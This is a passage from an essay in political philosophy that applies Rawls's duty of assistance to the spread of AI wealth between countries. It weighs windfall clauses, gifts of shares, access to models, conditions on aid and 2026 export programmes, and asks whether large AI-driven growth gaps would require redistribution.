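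How much this would raise depends on the schedule. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of that output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of it, and 20% on anything more. A company with profits of $1 trillion would owe $8.8 billion, which would close the gap in one burdened society but comes to only about $1.10 for each person in the world. *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that, under the clause, a small staff would be dividing less than 2% of a company's profits among billions of people, many of whom had lost their jobs to AI. On the invented schedule, a company with profits of $3 trillion would owe about $371 billion, or 12%, so the criticism applies more to the lower rates than to the idea of the clause.

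Companies may also abandon such promises. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned any excess to a nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025. In any case, the eighth principle binds peoples, so a government could not meet its duty by pointing to a promise it had no power to enforce, and a tax would be more reliable.

### Shares in AI companies

A leading state could give a burdened society shares in its AI companies instead of sending money every year. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a related arrangement, in which companies would develop artificial general intelligence under government rules and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. In one illustration, anyone may buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may hold shares with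 more votes.

He compares this with a project that the American government owns, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. For a project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned, it would be about 0.96. So even the very unequal stock market would spread ownership more widely than American nationalisation would.

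Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would have "very little influence per person", but he thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could also buy shares on their behalf. A burdened society's government has no money to invest, so this would help it little unless somebody gave it the shares.

A gift of shares could help a society that AI leaves with almost nothing to tax. The $70 billion fund that would yield $2.8 billion a year could hold shares in AI companies. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the fund would gain value as the companies did. The companies' value would presumably rise with the disruption they cause, so the society would receive the most when foreign AI was harming it most.

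The gift would need protection from bad government in the receiving country. A finance minister could quickly sell the shares, so the fund would need rules that let ministers spend the income but not the capital, and perhaps outside trustees for the first years.

The assistance would also have to continue if the recipient quarrelled with the leading state. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. They were responding to aggression, but a less scrupulous leading state could do the same to a poor country over a vote at the United Nations. Bostrom wants the host government to bind itself by law and treaty not to force foreign shareholders out, and he would place data centres in several countries, which could seize them as a last resort. A burdened society would seldom host a data centre, so it would have to rely on the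 treaty.

### Access to AI systems

People can use a model through an application, through an API that lets other software send requests to the company's servers, or by downloading the model itself if its weights are open. Donors can widen access by subsidising use, as Gavi does for vaccines, and companies can do so by charging less in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was at least a fifth of an average person's income in low-income countries.

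Access to AI gives a burdened society expertise that would take decades to build. A clinic without a doctor can get a second opinion, and a court with one clerk can keep its records in order. The society does not have to pay to develop its own model.

The benefits may still go mainly to people who are already well placed. In 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online, and one study found that 47% of city dwellers there had internet access, compared with 12% of people in the countryside. Free accounts would therefore reach lawyers in the capital before farmers, and the elite could capture most of the benefit even if no official stole anything.

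Rulers can misuse AI as well. A system that finds unpaid taxes can also find the government's critics. Rawls's second guideline makes this the most serious risk, because better tools do not make a regime less callous. A donor could reduce the risk by giving auditors, courts and any body that represents citizens the same access as the ministries, so that the government's power does not outgrow the checks on it.

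The remaining danger is dependence, since the supplier's government can threaten to withdraw the model. Clare, Manning and Dennis write in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, their summary of the GovAI report, that a leading state with geopolitical aims may consider the resulting influence "a positive feature". Under Rawls's third guideline, assistance that creates this influence fails, even if the services work well.

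### Computing power, skills and data

Sharing resources goes further by giving a country the means to adapt AI or build its own. Donors could pool computing power for several countries, pay for cloud services, train engineers, or publish data in languages that commercial models handle badly. Local developers could then work on local crops or diseases, or build systems that run where the internet is unreliable.

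Each of these resources is of little use without the others. Chips sit idle without trained people to run them, and those people leave if they have no chips to work with. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A burdened society would probably lose a larger share, so a donor that paid for its students to study abroad without also funding jobs in their own country might end up recruiting them for its own companies.

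Rawls's first guideline rules out some expensive gifts. A burdened society has no claim to help in competing with the leading laboratories, and a national supercomputer could easily become a prestige project for the minister who opened it. The second favours training people the state needs anyway, such as auditors, and above all people who can tell when an AI system is wrong.

Resources are also the hardest help to take back. Whoever controls the chips or the training methods can use them to build weapons or surveil the public, and having more developers near the frontier could increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to address access and safety together in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a University of Oxford paper. They define benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Their framework's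 three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. They also set out what recipient countries need to have in place first.

The second and third pillars can conflict, since a technique that improves a country's medicines may also help someone make a poison. If the leader alone decides which capabilities are dangerous, it can include any that would let a customer do without the leader's help. Recipients would have reason to accept a list of dangerous capabilities if they helped write it and the leader applied the same limits to what it sold elsewhere.

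Some help raises few of these problems. Dennis and colleagues would start immediately with internet connections, electricity-dependent digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health or farming. Starting there also makes sense for a donor that follows Rawls, because people can use a cable with whichever country's AI they later choose.

### One country's choice between two systems

Suppose the invented society of 20 million people wants AI for its health service, its courts and its tax office. The leader offers to pay for either of two systems. In the first, officials use the leader's best model through an interface that the supplier monitors. In the second, the government runs an open-weight model on 1,000 advanced chips in its own capital. These figures are invented too:

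| | Supervised access to the best model | Open model on local computers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million a year | $30 million a year, including new chips every five years |
| Ability | The best available | Some months behind |
| If the supplier withdraws | Services stop at once | Services continue until the chips wear out |
| Who can see misuse | The supplier | Perhaps nobody outside the government |
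| Local staff | A few | Enough engineers to run and secure a data centre |

Supervised access saves $10 million a year. If there is a 5% chance each year that the supplier or its government cuts the service off, the saving is worth the risk only if a cut-off would cost the country less than $200 million. The country's basic institutions cost $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, so a cut-off that wasted three days of their work would cost more than that.

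The better model might justify a greater risk. If it made those institutions 0.1% more productive than the open model would, it would add $30 million a year. Supervised access would then be the better choice unless a cut-off cost more than $800 million, the value of about ten days of their work. The choice therefore depends mainly on how quickly the ministries could return to working without AI. A health service, for example, could take the risk only if it still had paper records and trained clerks.

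The country could use the open model for work that must not stop, such as paying salaries and keeping court records, and the stronger model for work it could do without for a month, such as difficult diagnoses. This division also passes the test for having reached Rawls's target, because the institutions would keep running if the leader withdrew.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* describes an intermediate arrangement, though for allied countries in a joint American-led project. Users could reach the project's model directly, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country, which would then provide access. In a burdened society, a licensed local operator would make access harder to cut off suddenly, but it would also put a copy of the best model on computers that might be easier for thieves to break into than the developer's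 own.

Criminals could misuse either system. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI more widely could lead to more AI-enabled cyberattacks, and that some kinds of access make it impractical to recall a system once it has spread. They suggest that developers initially offer their strongest models only through an API, which makes it easier to enforce rules on use.

The danger of criminal misuse is a reason for care before a company releases a stronger open model, but a weak reason to deny a poor country's ministries a model that anyone can already download. Supervision does not remove the danger either, since a criminal could steal an official's login. A burdened society is an easy target with either system because it has few people to install updates and check backups. The leading state could protect that society more by training those people, and by using its own best model to search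 the ministries' software for flaws, than by choosing the right system for them.

Running a model at home would not make the country fully independent either, since it would need new chips every few years. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect in November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. The bureau cites the risk that the chips will be diverted. The rule also requires a licence for any data centre abroad that supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. A country on such a list would still have years to find another supplier, whereas one that relied on a model hosted abroad could lose access in an afternoon.

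The same rule makes it easier to export models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removes the Biden administration's general control on the weights of advanced models, which was never enforced.

### Conditions that a donor may attach

Rawls opposes paying other peoples to become more liberal (§11.3), but he does not want donors to ignore how rulers behave. In §15.3 he says that insisting on human rights may change ineffective regimes and rulers who have been callous about the public's well-being. He also allows donors to require that recipients consult women, and that any group representing women's fundamental interests include a majority of women. Because all decent peoples accept this condition, not only liberal ones, he thinks it does not improperly undermine the recipient's religion or culture.

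By Rawls's reasoning, a donor may attach a condition to AI assistance only if every decent people would accept the same requirement at home. It may insist that the government not use the system to persecute a minority, that clinics serve women as well as men, and that courts make a person, and not only a machine, responsible for each conviction. It may not insist on competitive elections, because a decent people such as Kazanistan need not hold them.

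The test gives an awkward result for a free press. Rawls relies on Sen's work on famines, and Sen argues that elections and a free press make governments prevent them. If Sen is right, the most useful condition a donor could impose may be a liberal one. Rawls would let the donor recommend these reforms, because he allows advice, but not make food or medicine depend on them. A donor could also publish what its AI system learned about harvests and prices, so that citizens knew of a coming shortage as soon as their rulers did.

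Conditions that serve the donor are much harder to justify. Dennis and colleagues mention contracts that forbid the recipient from developing competing models or require it to use the provider's cloud. They compare these contracts with green technology projects under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, where restrictive intellectual property clauses made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology. Such clauses work against the aim of assistance because they make the recipient more dependent on the donor.

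Safety conditions fall between these cases. *International Institutions for Advanced AI (2023)* suggests that an international body could offer access to safe AI as an incentive for countries to accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers the same idea from the American side, asking how money or monitored access could persuade states to join a coalition on safe AI, or help secure the American lead to allow more time for safety work. It also distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. This distinction matters to Rawls because a country can receive generous payments from a coalition and still have no part in making its rules.

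Bargains like these are fair enough between countries that can refuse them. A burdened society often cannot, and the leader may not bargain with the aid it owes that society under the eighth principle. The leader may still require good security before it hands over a powerful model, because that condition addresses the danger of the model itself. But it may not withhold money for schools until the government signs an AI treaty. Once it has met its duty, it may offer additional aid in return for a signature.

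A donor also needs to decide beforehand what happens if the recipient breaks a condition. If the police start using a translation system to track a minority, the donor should be able to withdraw that system and leave the clinics' system in place. If the agreement allows only complete withdrawal, the donor would have to either punish patients for what the police did or impose no sanction.

### What governments were offering at the end of 2026

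The largest offers in 2026 are sales. In November the US Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms including Microsoft and IBM, to sell complete packages of American chips, models, security and applications abroad, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Official documents call this the American SI Exports Program, as they now often say "super intelligence" instead of AI. The government promotes the groups' products and gives them priority for export licences and federal finance. The department's web page *AI Consortia* calls the standing groups a "menu" that officials will offer to foreign buyers.

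The United States could lend very large sums for AI exports. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the federal agency that finances American exports, authorised less than $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023, according to figures in the GovAI report. When it launched its ExportAI initiative in May 2026, EXIM (2026) spoke of "potentially billions". The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts the bank's unused lending capacity at more than $100 billion. Buyers have to repay this credit and can spend it only on American products.

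These terms serve the seller's position first, although selling AI to poor countries is not wrong and Rawls expects trade to benefit both sides. The bank wants to deploy American AI "before our competitors can gain ground". The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, so a buyer cannot use it to combine an American data centre with a Chinese open model (Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, 2026).

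Supporters of the policy openly want recipients to keep relying on American AI. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht writes that America needs to export "lasting path dependence". He adds that this gives sellers a reason to supply something useful, because a disappointed buyer might turn to China. The Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* favours cloud services partly for their "stickiness", and describes many developing countries as future customers and potential footholds for Chinese competitors. A donor following Rawls would want to know how easily the recipient could leave, whereas these supporters count difficulty in leaving as a success.

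Parts of the American offer come closer to assistance. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced a Peace Corps programme of technical volunteers for public services and a Treasury fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI, but gave no sums. It also promised to include partner countries' own AI companies in the export packages, which might help those countries build some skills. But it presented all of these measures as ways to spread American technology, and the volunteers will go to countries that import that technology.

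Not all of the programme's critics think it is too self-interested. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, fear that the government will merely approve deals that industry would have made anyway, and want it to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft. If they are right about the deals, the programme will do little for burdened societies, because industry would leave them out.

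The department's November agreement with Qatar shows where chips go when they are allocated through sales. Through 2028 the United States will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips, 100,000 of them for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for data centres that American companies run there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks address the danger of the product, as fair conditions should. But Qatar is one of the richest countries in the world and has no claim to assistance.

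China's offers are mixed as well. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, which suits Rawls's second guideline because it helps with skills, but this comes to seven or eight places per country each year across some 130 developing countries. Chinese companies' open-weight models are probably worth more to poor countries, since a government can keep and change them. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* notes that Chinese companies also win contracts where capital is scarce because the state backs their financing. But a loan tied to Chinese equipment creates the same dependence as one tied to American equipment.

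Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect this rivalry to strengthen both powers. They compare benefit sharing to foreign aid, as a way for powers to compete for influence, and say poorer countries are finding it harder to choose their allies and suppliers. Yet a buyer is better off with two competing sellers than with one, as long as the buyer can still switch. India's market is large enough for it to bargain with both, and Wiaterek and Snoeij ask whether it could use this to win better terms for others. A burdened society could not bargain this way alone, but a group of them buying together might.

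The United Nations has proposed the form of help that most resembles the assistance Rawls describes. Guterres has asked for a global fund of $3 billion to build AI skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. A common fund would make it harder for one donor to demand favours. But contributions would be voluntary, and the whole fund would equal a small part of the tens of billions of dollars that, according to the Commerce Department, Qatar expects to spend on chips.

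*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance (2026)* goes further and proposes controlled transfers of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries. One of its models is TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. TRIPS is not an encouraging precedent, because it requires rich countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the poorest countries but lets each rich country decide how.

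A leader could turn much of its export programme into assistance by changing the terms. It could lend to burdened societies without requiring them to buy its products, pay the staff who run the systems until those societies could pay them, and guarantee that ministries could move their records and software to a rival's model free of charge. Some customers would leave, which would be evidence that they could manage without the leader.

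## Testing whether an AI windfall requires redistribution after all

A state leading in AI that helped every burdened society on such terms would have met its duty under the eighth principle. It might still be ten times as rich as other well-ordered peoples, and the gap might grow every year. Rawls argues in §16 that justice would require no further transfers. Cosmopolitans disagree, and transformative AI strengthens their case, because it could widen the wealth gap between countries much faster than anything Rawls considered.

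### Why Rawls rejects permanent transfers

Rawls does not think equality between peoples is good in itself. He holds in §16.1 that inequality is unjust only when it has unjust effects on relations among peoples or on the institutions they share.

He defends this in §16.2 with two examples. In the first, two liberal or decent countries start with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later the industrial country is twice as rich. In the second, both countries treat women justly and start with fast population growth. In one, women flourish in politics and business, and the population gradually stops growing. In the other, women freely hold religious and social values that keep the birth rate high. The country whose population stopped growing ends up twice as rich. A global egalitarian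 principle without a target would tax the richer country for as long as the gap lasted. Rawls finds that unacceptable because both peoples were free, responsible and able to make their own decisions.

Rawls's argument also relies on his view that wealth comes mainly from political culture, so a people without oil or good soil has no complaint about lacking them. He cites the historian David Landes, who called the discovery of oil a "monumental misfortune" for the Arab world, although Rawls thinks Landes sometimes argues the point a little too strongly.

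In §16.3 Rawls imagines two societies that are both just by the standards of *A Theory of Justice*, but the poorest people in one are worse off than the poorest in the other. He supposes that a transfer could help the worse-off group without making either society less just. He says the Law of Peoples "is indifferent between the two distributions", because it is concerned with whether societies are just and stable. A cosmopolitan would prefer the transfer, because it would improve the life of the worst-off person in the world.

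Many people will find this indifference hard to accept whatever happens with AI. Rawls faces a harder test if someone who agrees with him about the pastoral country cannot agree about a country that has fallen behind because of AI.

### Beitz and Pogge's alternatives, and Freeman's defence of Rawls

Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, proposed two principles in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). His *resource redistribution principle* would apply even if countries did not trade. Because natural resources are unevenly distributed, it would give each society a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs. His *global distribution principle* applies once trade has joined countries in a single system of cooperation. It extends the *difference principle* from *A Theory of Justice* to the whole world, allowing economic inequalities only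 if they benefit the worst-off.

The resource principle would apply to little of a leading state's AI wealth, because people make AI models rather than finding them in nature. The global distribution principle would apply to nearly all of it, and would let the state be richer than others only to the extent that this helped the world's poorest people. The principle might still permit large differences in wealth. If heavy taxes on AI companies delayed cheap medicines, for example, the poorest might do better under lighter taxes.

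In *Rawls's Law of Peoples* (2000), Beitz traced his main disagreement with Rawls to Rawls's treatment of societies as moral agents with their own interests and responsibility over time. This matters in the pastoral country, where a child born 25 years after the decision had no part in it but will grow up with about half the income of a child across the border. Rawls could answer that every generation also inherits its predecessors' debts and forests, and that a people remains responsible for a policy it can change. That answer is reasonable as long as the child's generation can actually change the policy.

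Thomas Pogge proposes a *global resources dividend*, under which countries would pay an international fund for the world's poor a small share of the value of any natural resources they used or sold. Countries would keep control of their resources and could leave them in the ground. Pogge does not regard the payment as charity, because he thinks rich countries are violating a duty not to uphold economic institutions that keep others poor. He estimated that a 1% dividend would raise $300 billion a year, or $250 for each person in the poorest fifth of the world. The fund could bypass governments that would steal the money, and participating countries could tax their trade with any country that refused to pay.

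Pogge's resources dividend would capture only part of an AI windfall. If AI raised the leading state's income tenfold while tripling its use of resources, the payment would triple but fall by 70% as a share of income. A tax on AI profits would fit Pogge's reasoning about institutions better than the dividend does.

Rawls's reply to Pogge is milder than his reply to Beitz. He asks whether the dividend has a target. If it ended once the poor were citizens of a liberal society or members of a decent one, it would differ from the duty of assistance mostly in taxation and administration. Pogge told Rawls that his own view had a target and a cut-off. Rawls's main dispute is therefore with those who think the payments should continue after every people can manage its own affairs.

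Freeman (2006), in *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice*, defends Rawls against his critics. He argues that the difference principle guides the design of property and the other institutions on which production and exchange depend, and is not a formula for handing out money. It therefore needs a legislature to apply it and a legal system to apply it to, which he argues no feasible world state could supply. He adds that the principle's form of reciprocity suits only free and equal citizens who are "socially productive and politically autonomous".

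This is a strong objection to a global difference principle, but a much weaker one to Pogge's dividend, which a treaty could establish. AI also creates a problem for the part of the objection about productive citizens. If AI did most of the work in the leading country, many of its own citizens would contribute no more to production than foreigners do. Freeman would hardly want them to lose their share. He could say that they still live under the same laws and help to make them, but then their claim would rest on shared laws rather than work. Foreigners would gain a similar claim to the extent that the leading country's decisions about AI governed their lives as laws do.

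### Two countries growing at 2% and 10%

Suppose two well-ordered countries have equal populations and an income of $20,000 a head. One grows at 2% a year. The other leads in transformative AI and grows at 10%. After 30 years their incomes are:

- 20,000 × 1.02³⁰, or about $36,000
- 20,000 × 1.10³⁰, or about $349,000

The faster country is then about 9.6 times as rich. It passes Rawls's factor of two after only nine years.

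The slower country has still become 81% richer, so nobody in this example has to be worse off than before, and the country has no claim to assistance. But transferring 1% of the faster country's income in year 30 would raise the slower country's income by 9.6% and cost the faster country a little over five weeks of growth.

If the slower country chose its path, Rawls's verdict seems right. A people might keep AI out of its classrooms, courts and most workplaces because it values having humans do this work. If it understood the consequences, it would have no good reason to make others bear them. The pastoral country could change its mind and industrialise later, presumably by buying machines from its neighbour, but a people that renounced AI for ten years might find that it could no longer catch up. Its choice would be fair only if it had understood this risk at the time.

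Suppose the slower country wanted AI as much as the leader did but lacked the electricity, chips and companies. Its people are as free and responsible as the leader's, but their decisions no longer explain the gap, so Rawls's example no longer supports leaving the gap alone. A critic would still need a further reason why the leader owes a share of its income, because bad luck is not always injustice and, on Rawls's account, peoples have no fundamental interest in wealth beyond what just institutions need.

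Rawls also addresses countries that are merely unlucky. In §16.1 he says a people dissatisfied with its wealth can keep increasing its savings or, if that isn't feasible, borrow from other peoples.

### Whether the slower country could save or borrow its way back

*Global Justice and Domestic Institutions* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, suggests that Rawls may have been thinking of the economist Robert Solow's growth model. In that model, a country's saving rate and population growth rate determine its level of income, and a decent government can influence both. Rawls's two examples fit the model, since one concerns saving and the other population.

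But in Solow's model, lasting growth in income per head comes from technology, and saving more or slowing population growth can't replace it. In a common version, where capital earns a third of all income, long-run income rises with the square root of the saving rate. A country that saves 20% of its income would have to save 80% to double its long-run income. Even if it saved everything, its income would be only 2.2 times as high, far short of 9.6. Population policy does even less. If machines wear out at 5% a year and technology improves by 2%, cutting population growth from 2% to zero raises income per head by about 13%.

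Borrowing could pay for imported technology, but the AI boom may make it expensive. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) uses a model of small open economies in which well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and gain at once. Emerging and developing economies in the model adopt it later, and their growth suffers at first because capital costs more. Suppose lenders can earn 12% on data centres in the leading country and demand the same rate elsewhere. A slower country that borrows $10 billion at that rate for projects returning 7% loses $500 million a year.

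The same study also gives Rawls some support. The divergence in its model is temporary, though it may last a long time, and reforms that raise productivity and skills bring adoption forward. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, similarly recommend that countries with low human capital invest in their ability to learn and adapt rather than rely on access to AI alone. Such efforts depend on schools and honest government, which are largely a people's own responsibility.

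Other causes are outside its control, such as the prices and conditions that foreign AI suppliers set. *AI as a Service* (2026), from AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, recommends neither self-sufficiency nor passive dependence on these suppliers.

Countries can also stay poor without anyone having chosen it. The economist William Easterly, cited in the course notes, argues that skills are worth more where other people are skilled too, so where few people are skilled, few have reason to train. Of the countries with less than a quarter of the world's average income per head in 1962, 76% were still in that group in 1984. Easterly's remedy is a government strong enough to invest and accountable enough not to steal, which again sounds like Rawls. But according to the course notes, if access to technology, trade or finance depends on global institutions, the duty of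 assistance "seems inadequate" to give a people control of its future.

That objection rests on Rawls's own aim, stated in §16.2, that assistance should enable societies to "determine the path of their own future for themselves". A people that has fair elections but cannot obtain the technology its income depends on can decide much less about its future than he supposed. A modest extension of his theory would require the leader to keep technology and finance open to such a people on fair terms, but not to make payments to a people that declined the opportunity.

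### Whether so large a gap is likely

Most economic forecasts imply a much smaller gap. Cerutti and colleagues estimate that AI could make the American economy between 1.9% and 5.6% larger over a decade. Growing at 10% a year instead of 2% for a decade would make it 113% larger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, lists estimates of AI's effect on output from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. These estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The list also includes a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, who calculated that the economy could grow by 45% a year if machines did every human task. After ten years, such an economy would be 34 times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 2% a year.

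The Council's lower estimates do not rule out a large gap, because its analysis leaves out AI that can do everything. The Industrial Revolution also gives some reason for concern. UNDP notes that there was almost no income gap between the world's regions in 1800, before the Industrial Revolution created one.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, considers whether one country could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on building more of them, which would produce more output, and its growth would speed up as its economy got larger.

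In Davidson's simplest formula, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. The economy's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size. If k is 0.02, economies of size 1 and 2 start out growing at 2% and 4% a year. After 20 years their sizes are 1.7 and 10, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 6. After 24 years the ratio is 26. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after 25 years, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

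Davidson then considers obstacles to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. No country can make advanced chips alone, so a leader that cut off trade might lose most of its output for a time. It might accept this if it could grow fast enough to make up the loss quickly.

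Davidson takes the spread of technology most seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, who would then build the new robots in Germany. He concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort would reduce the leading country's income in the short run and, if the country were the United States, conflict with many American values.

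A critic answers in *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, that copying happens at human speed. If the leader's economy were developing 100 times as fast as usual, followers who needed months to take a product apart would always be copying something obsolete. Davidson replies that the followers would have capable AI too, and that Germany could tax whatever companies made on its soil. The critic doubts that AI six months behind would be good enough. Davidson has since become more worried about concentration. He told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that there was perhaps a 50% chance within five years of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and that the United States might control the strongest systems almost alone.

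Their disagreement affects how we should judge the leader. If Davidson's essay is right, an extreme gap would open only because the leader kept its technology from others. The leader could not then compare its wealth to that of Rawls's industrial country, which did nothing to hold its neighbour back. Unless a real danger justified the restrictions, the gap would be an unjustified effect that peoples must correct under §4.5, much like the effects of an attempted monopoly. If the critic is right, the gap could open even if the leader sold its products freely. Nobody would have acted wrongly, and any case for narrowing the gap would have to rest on its consequences.

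### Three reasons to care about the gap

Rawls gives three reasons for reducing inequality within a country and considers in §16.1 how far each applies between peoples.

To relieve hardship, a country should narrow the gap between its rich and poor until the poorest have enough to use their freedoms and lead worthwhile lives. Once they do, the remaining gap does not matter. Between peoples, the duty of assistance serves this purpose, and a country with $36,000 per person is well past the point where that duty ends.

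A gap between countries can still cause hardship by raising the cost of basic institutions, because doctors and engineers can move to richer countries. In the earlier example, a burdened society needed $1,500 a head to run its courts, schools and clinics. If half of that money went to staff who could work abroad, and the society had to double their pay to keep them, the cost would rise to $2,250. The society could then claim more assistance, but countries that can already support their basic institutions would not gain a reason to demand a smaller gap.

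Large wealth gaps within a society can stigmatize poorer citizens, leading others to treat them as inferiors. Rawls accepts that this would be unjust between peoples too, if the citizens of a poorer country had good reason to feel inferior. He thinks they would have none once every people had a liberal or decent government, because each could decide for itself how much wealth mattered, and could save or borrow if it wanted more. This argument is weaker for a country that cannot catch up by saving or borrowing.

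Even so, a country can be poorer than another without being treated as inferior. The citizens of a slower country could keep their self-respect if the leading state's officials answered their letters, its courts heard their complaints and its companies sold them the same products. They would have good reason to feel inferior if the leading state reserved its best medical AI for its own citizens and expected them to be grateful for an older version. The direct remedy is to end that treatment, which may not require equal incomes.

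Wealth can also buy unfair influence over political decisions that everyone should share in. Within a single society, Rawls calls for publicly funded election campaigns and fair equality of opportunity for people of every class. He says fairness also has an important role in the political processes of the Society of Peoples, "analogous to, though not the same as," its role within a society.

This reason can justify narrowing a gap within Rawls's own theory. He holds that inequality between peoples is unjust when it has unjust effects on their shared institutions, and a large enough gap would have such effects. Suppose the two countries in the example finance a joint organisation in proportion to their incomes. Each pays half at the start, but after 30 years the faster-growing country pays 91% and could force the organisation to close by leaving. It could also fund most of the research the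 organisation relies on, and send 40 negotiators advised by the best AI to meet the slower-growing country's two. Rawls expects richer peoples to contribute more and receive more in return, but he does not let them dictate the rules.

The American foreign-policy scholar Sam Winter-Levy raises a useful objection in the LessWrong discussion, though he is writing about domination, not Rawls. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. So wealth does not automatically turn into power. Davidson replies that a country with so large an economic lead might eventually find a way to disarm them. But most peoples have no nuclear weapons, and fair politics cannot depend on having them.

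Peoples should first try to keep wealth out of international politics, as Rawls tries to keep it out of domestic politics. They could limit any one country to, say, a fifth of an international organisation's budget, pay for poorer members' delegations, and give every delegation the same AI. But Rawls does not think election rules are enough within a democracy, since he also asks for a decent distribution of income and wealth. If small countries still voted as the leading country wished because they feared for their trade, the same reasoning would support reducing the wealth gap itself.

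An AI windfall might still require redistribution if the resulting gap between countries corrupted their shared institutions, though Rawls seems to rule this out. He writes in §16.3 that once societies are just, no society has a justifiable reason to ask for further reductions in material inequality. He also says that equal representation in the second original position gives peoples their basic fairness. But that representation makes only the choice of rules fair, and does not stop a rich country from bending them later. The passage in §16.3 is easier to reconcile with §16.1 if it describes a world whose shared institutions already work fairly. On that reading, it would no longer apply once the gap had corrupted those institutions.

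The goal would be for all peoples to take part as equals, which might require much less than equal incomes. Annual payments could defeat that goal. To limit the income gap in year 30 to a factor of five, the faster country would have to hand over about 8% of its income, a payment worth 77% of what the slower country earned for itself. Payments that large, like permanent assistance, would leave the recipient dependent on the payer, so it would be better to spread the technology or give the slower country assets of its own.

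### Stronger duties by other routes

Some writers argue for wider duties without relying on Rawls's parties. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) uses the *capabilities approach* of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges institutions by what each person is able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and thinks justice requires a minimum level of each for everyone. Her ten global principles include duties for rich countries to give poorer ones a substantial part of their national income and for multinational companies to promote capabilities wherever they operate.

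Like Rawls's duty of assistance, Nussbaum's approach sets a target, but the target applies to individuals. Rawls's eighth principle gives a democracy such as India no claim to assistance, however poor some of its villages are. Under Nussbaum's approach, a villager there who lacks basic health care has a claim on the world, and the leader could not dismiss that claim on the grounds that India holds fair elections.

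Sahebi and Formosa are as concerned with harm as with sharing gains. AI depends on minerals from mines that pollute water and injure workers, including children, and on poorly paid workers who sort disturbing training material. They argue that poorer countries bear these harms while richer ones collect most of the benefits. They propose checking how a system affects people's capabilities before anyone uses it in health, education or employment, enforcing global standards on pay and mental-health support, and investing in languages that AI handles badly.

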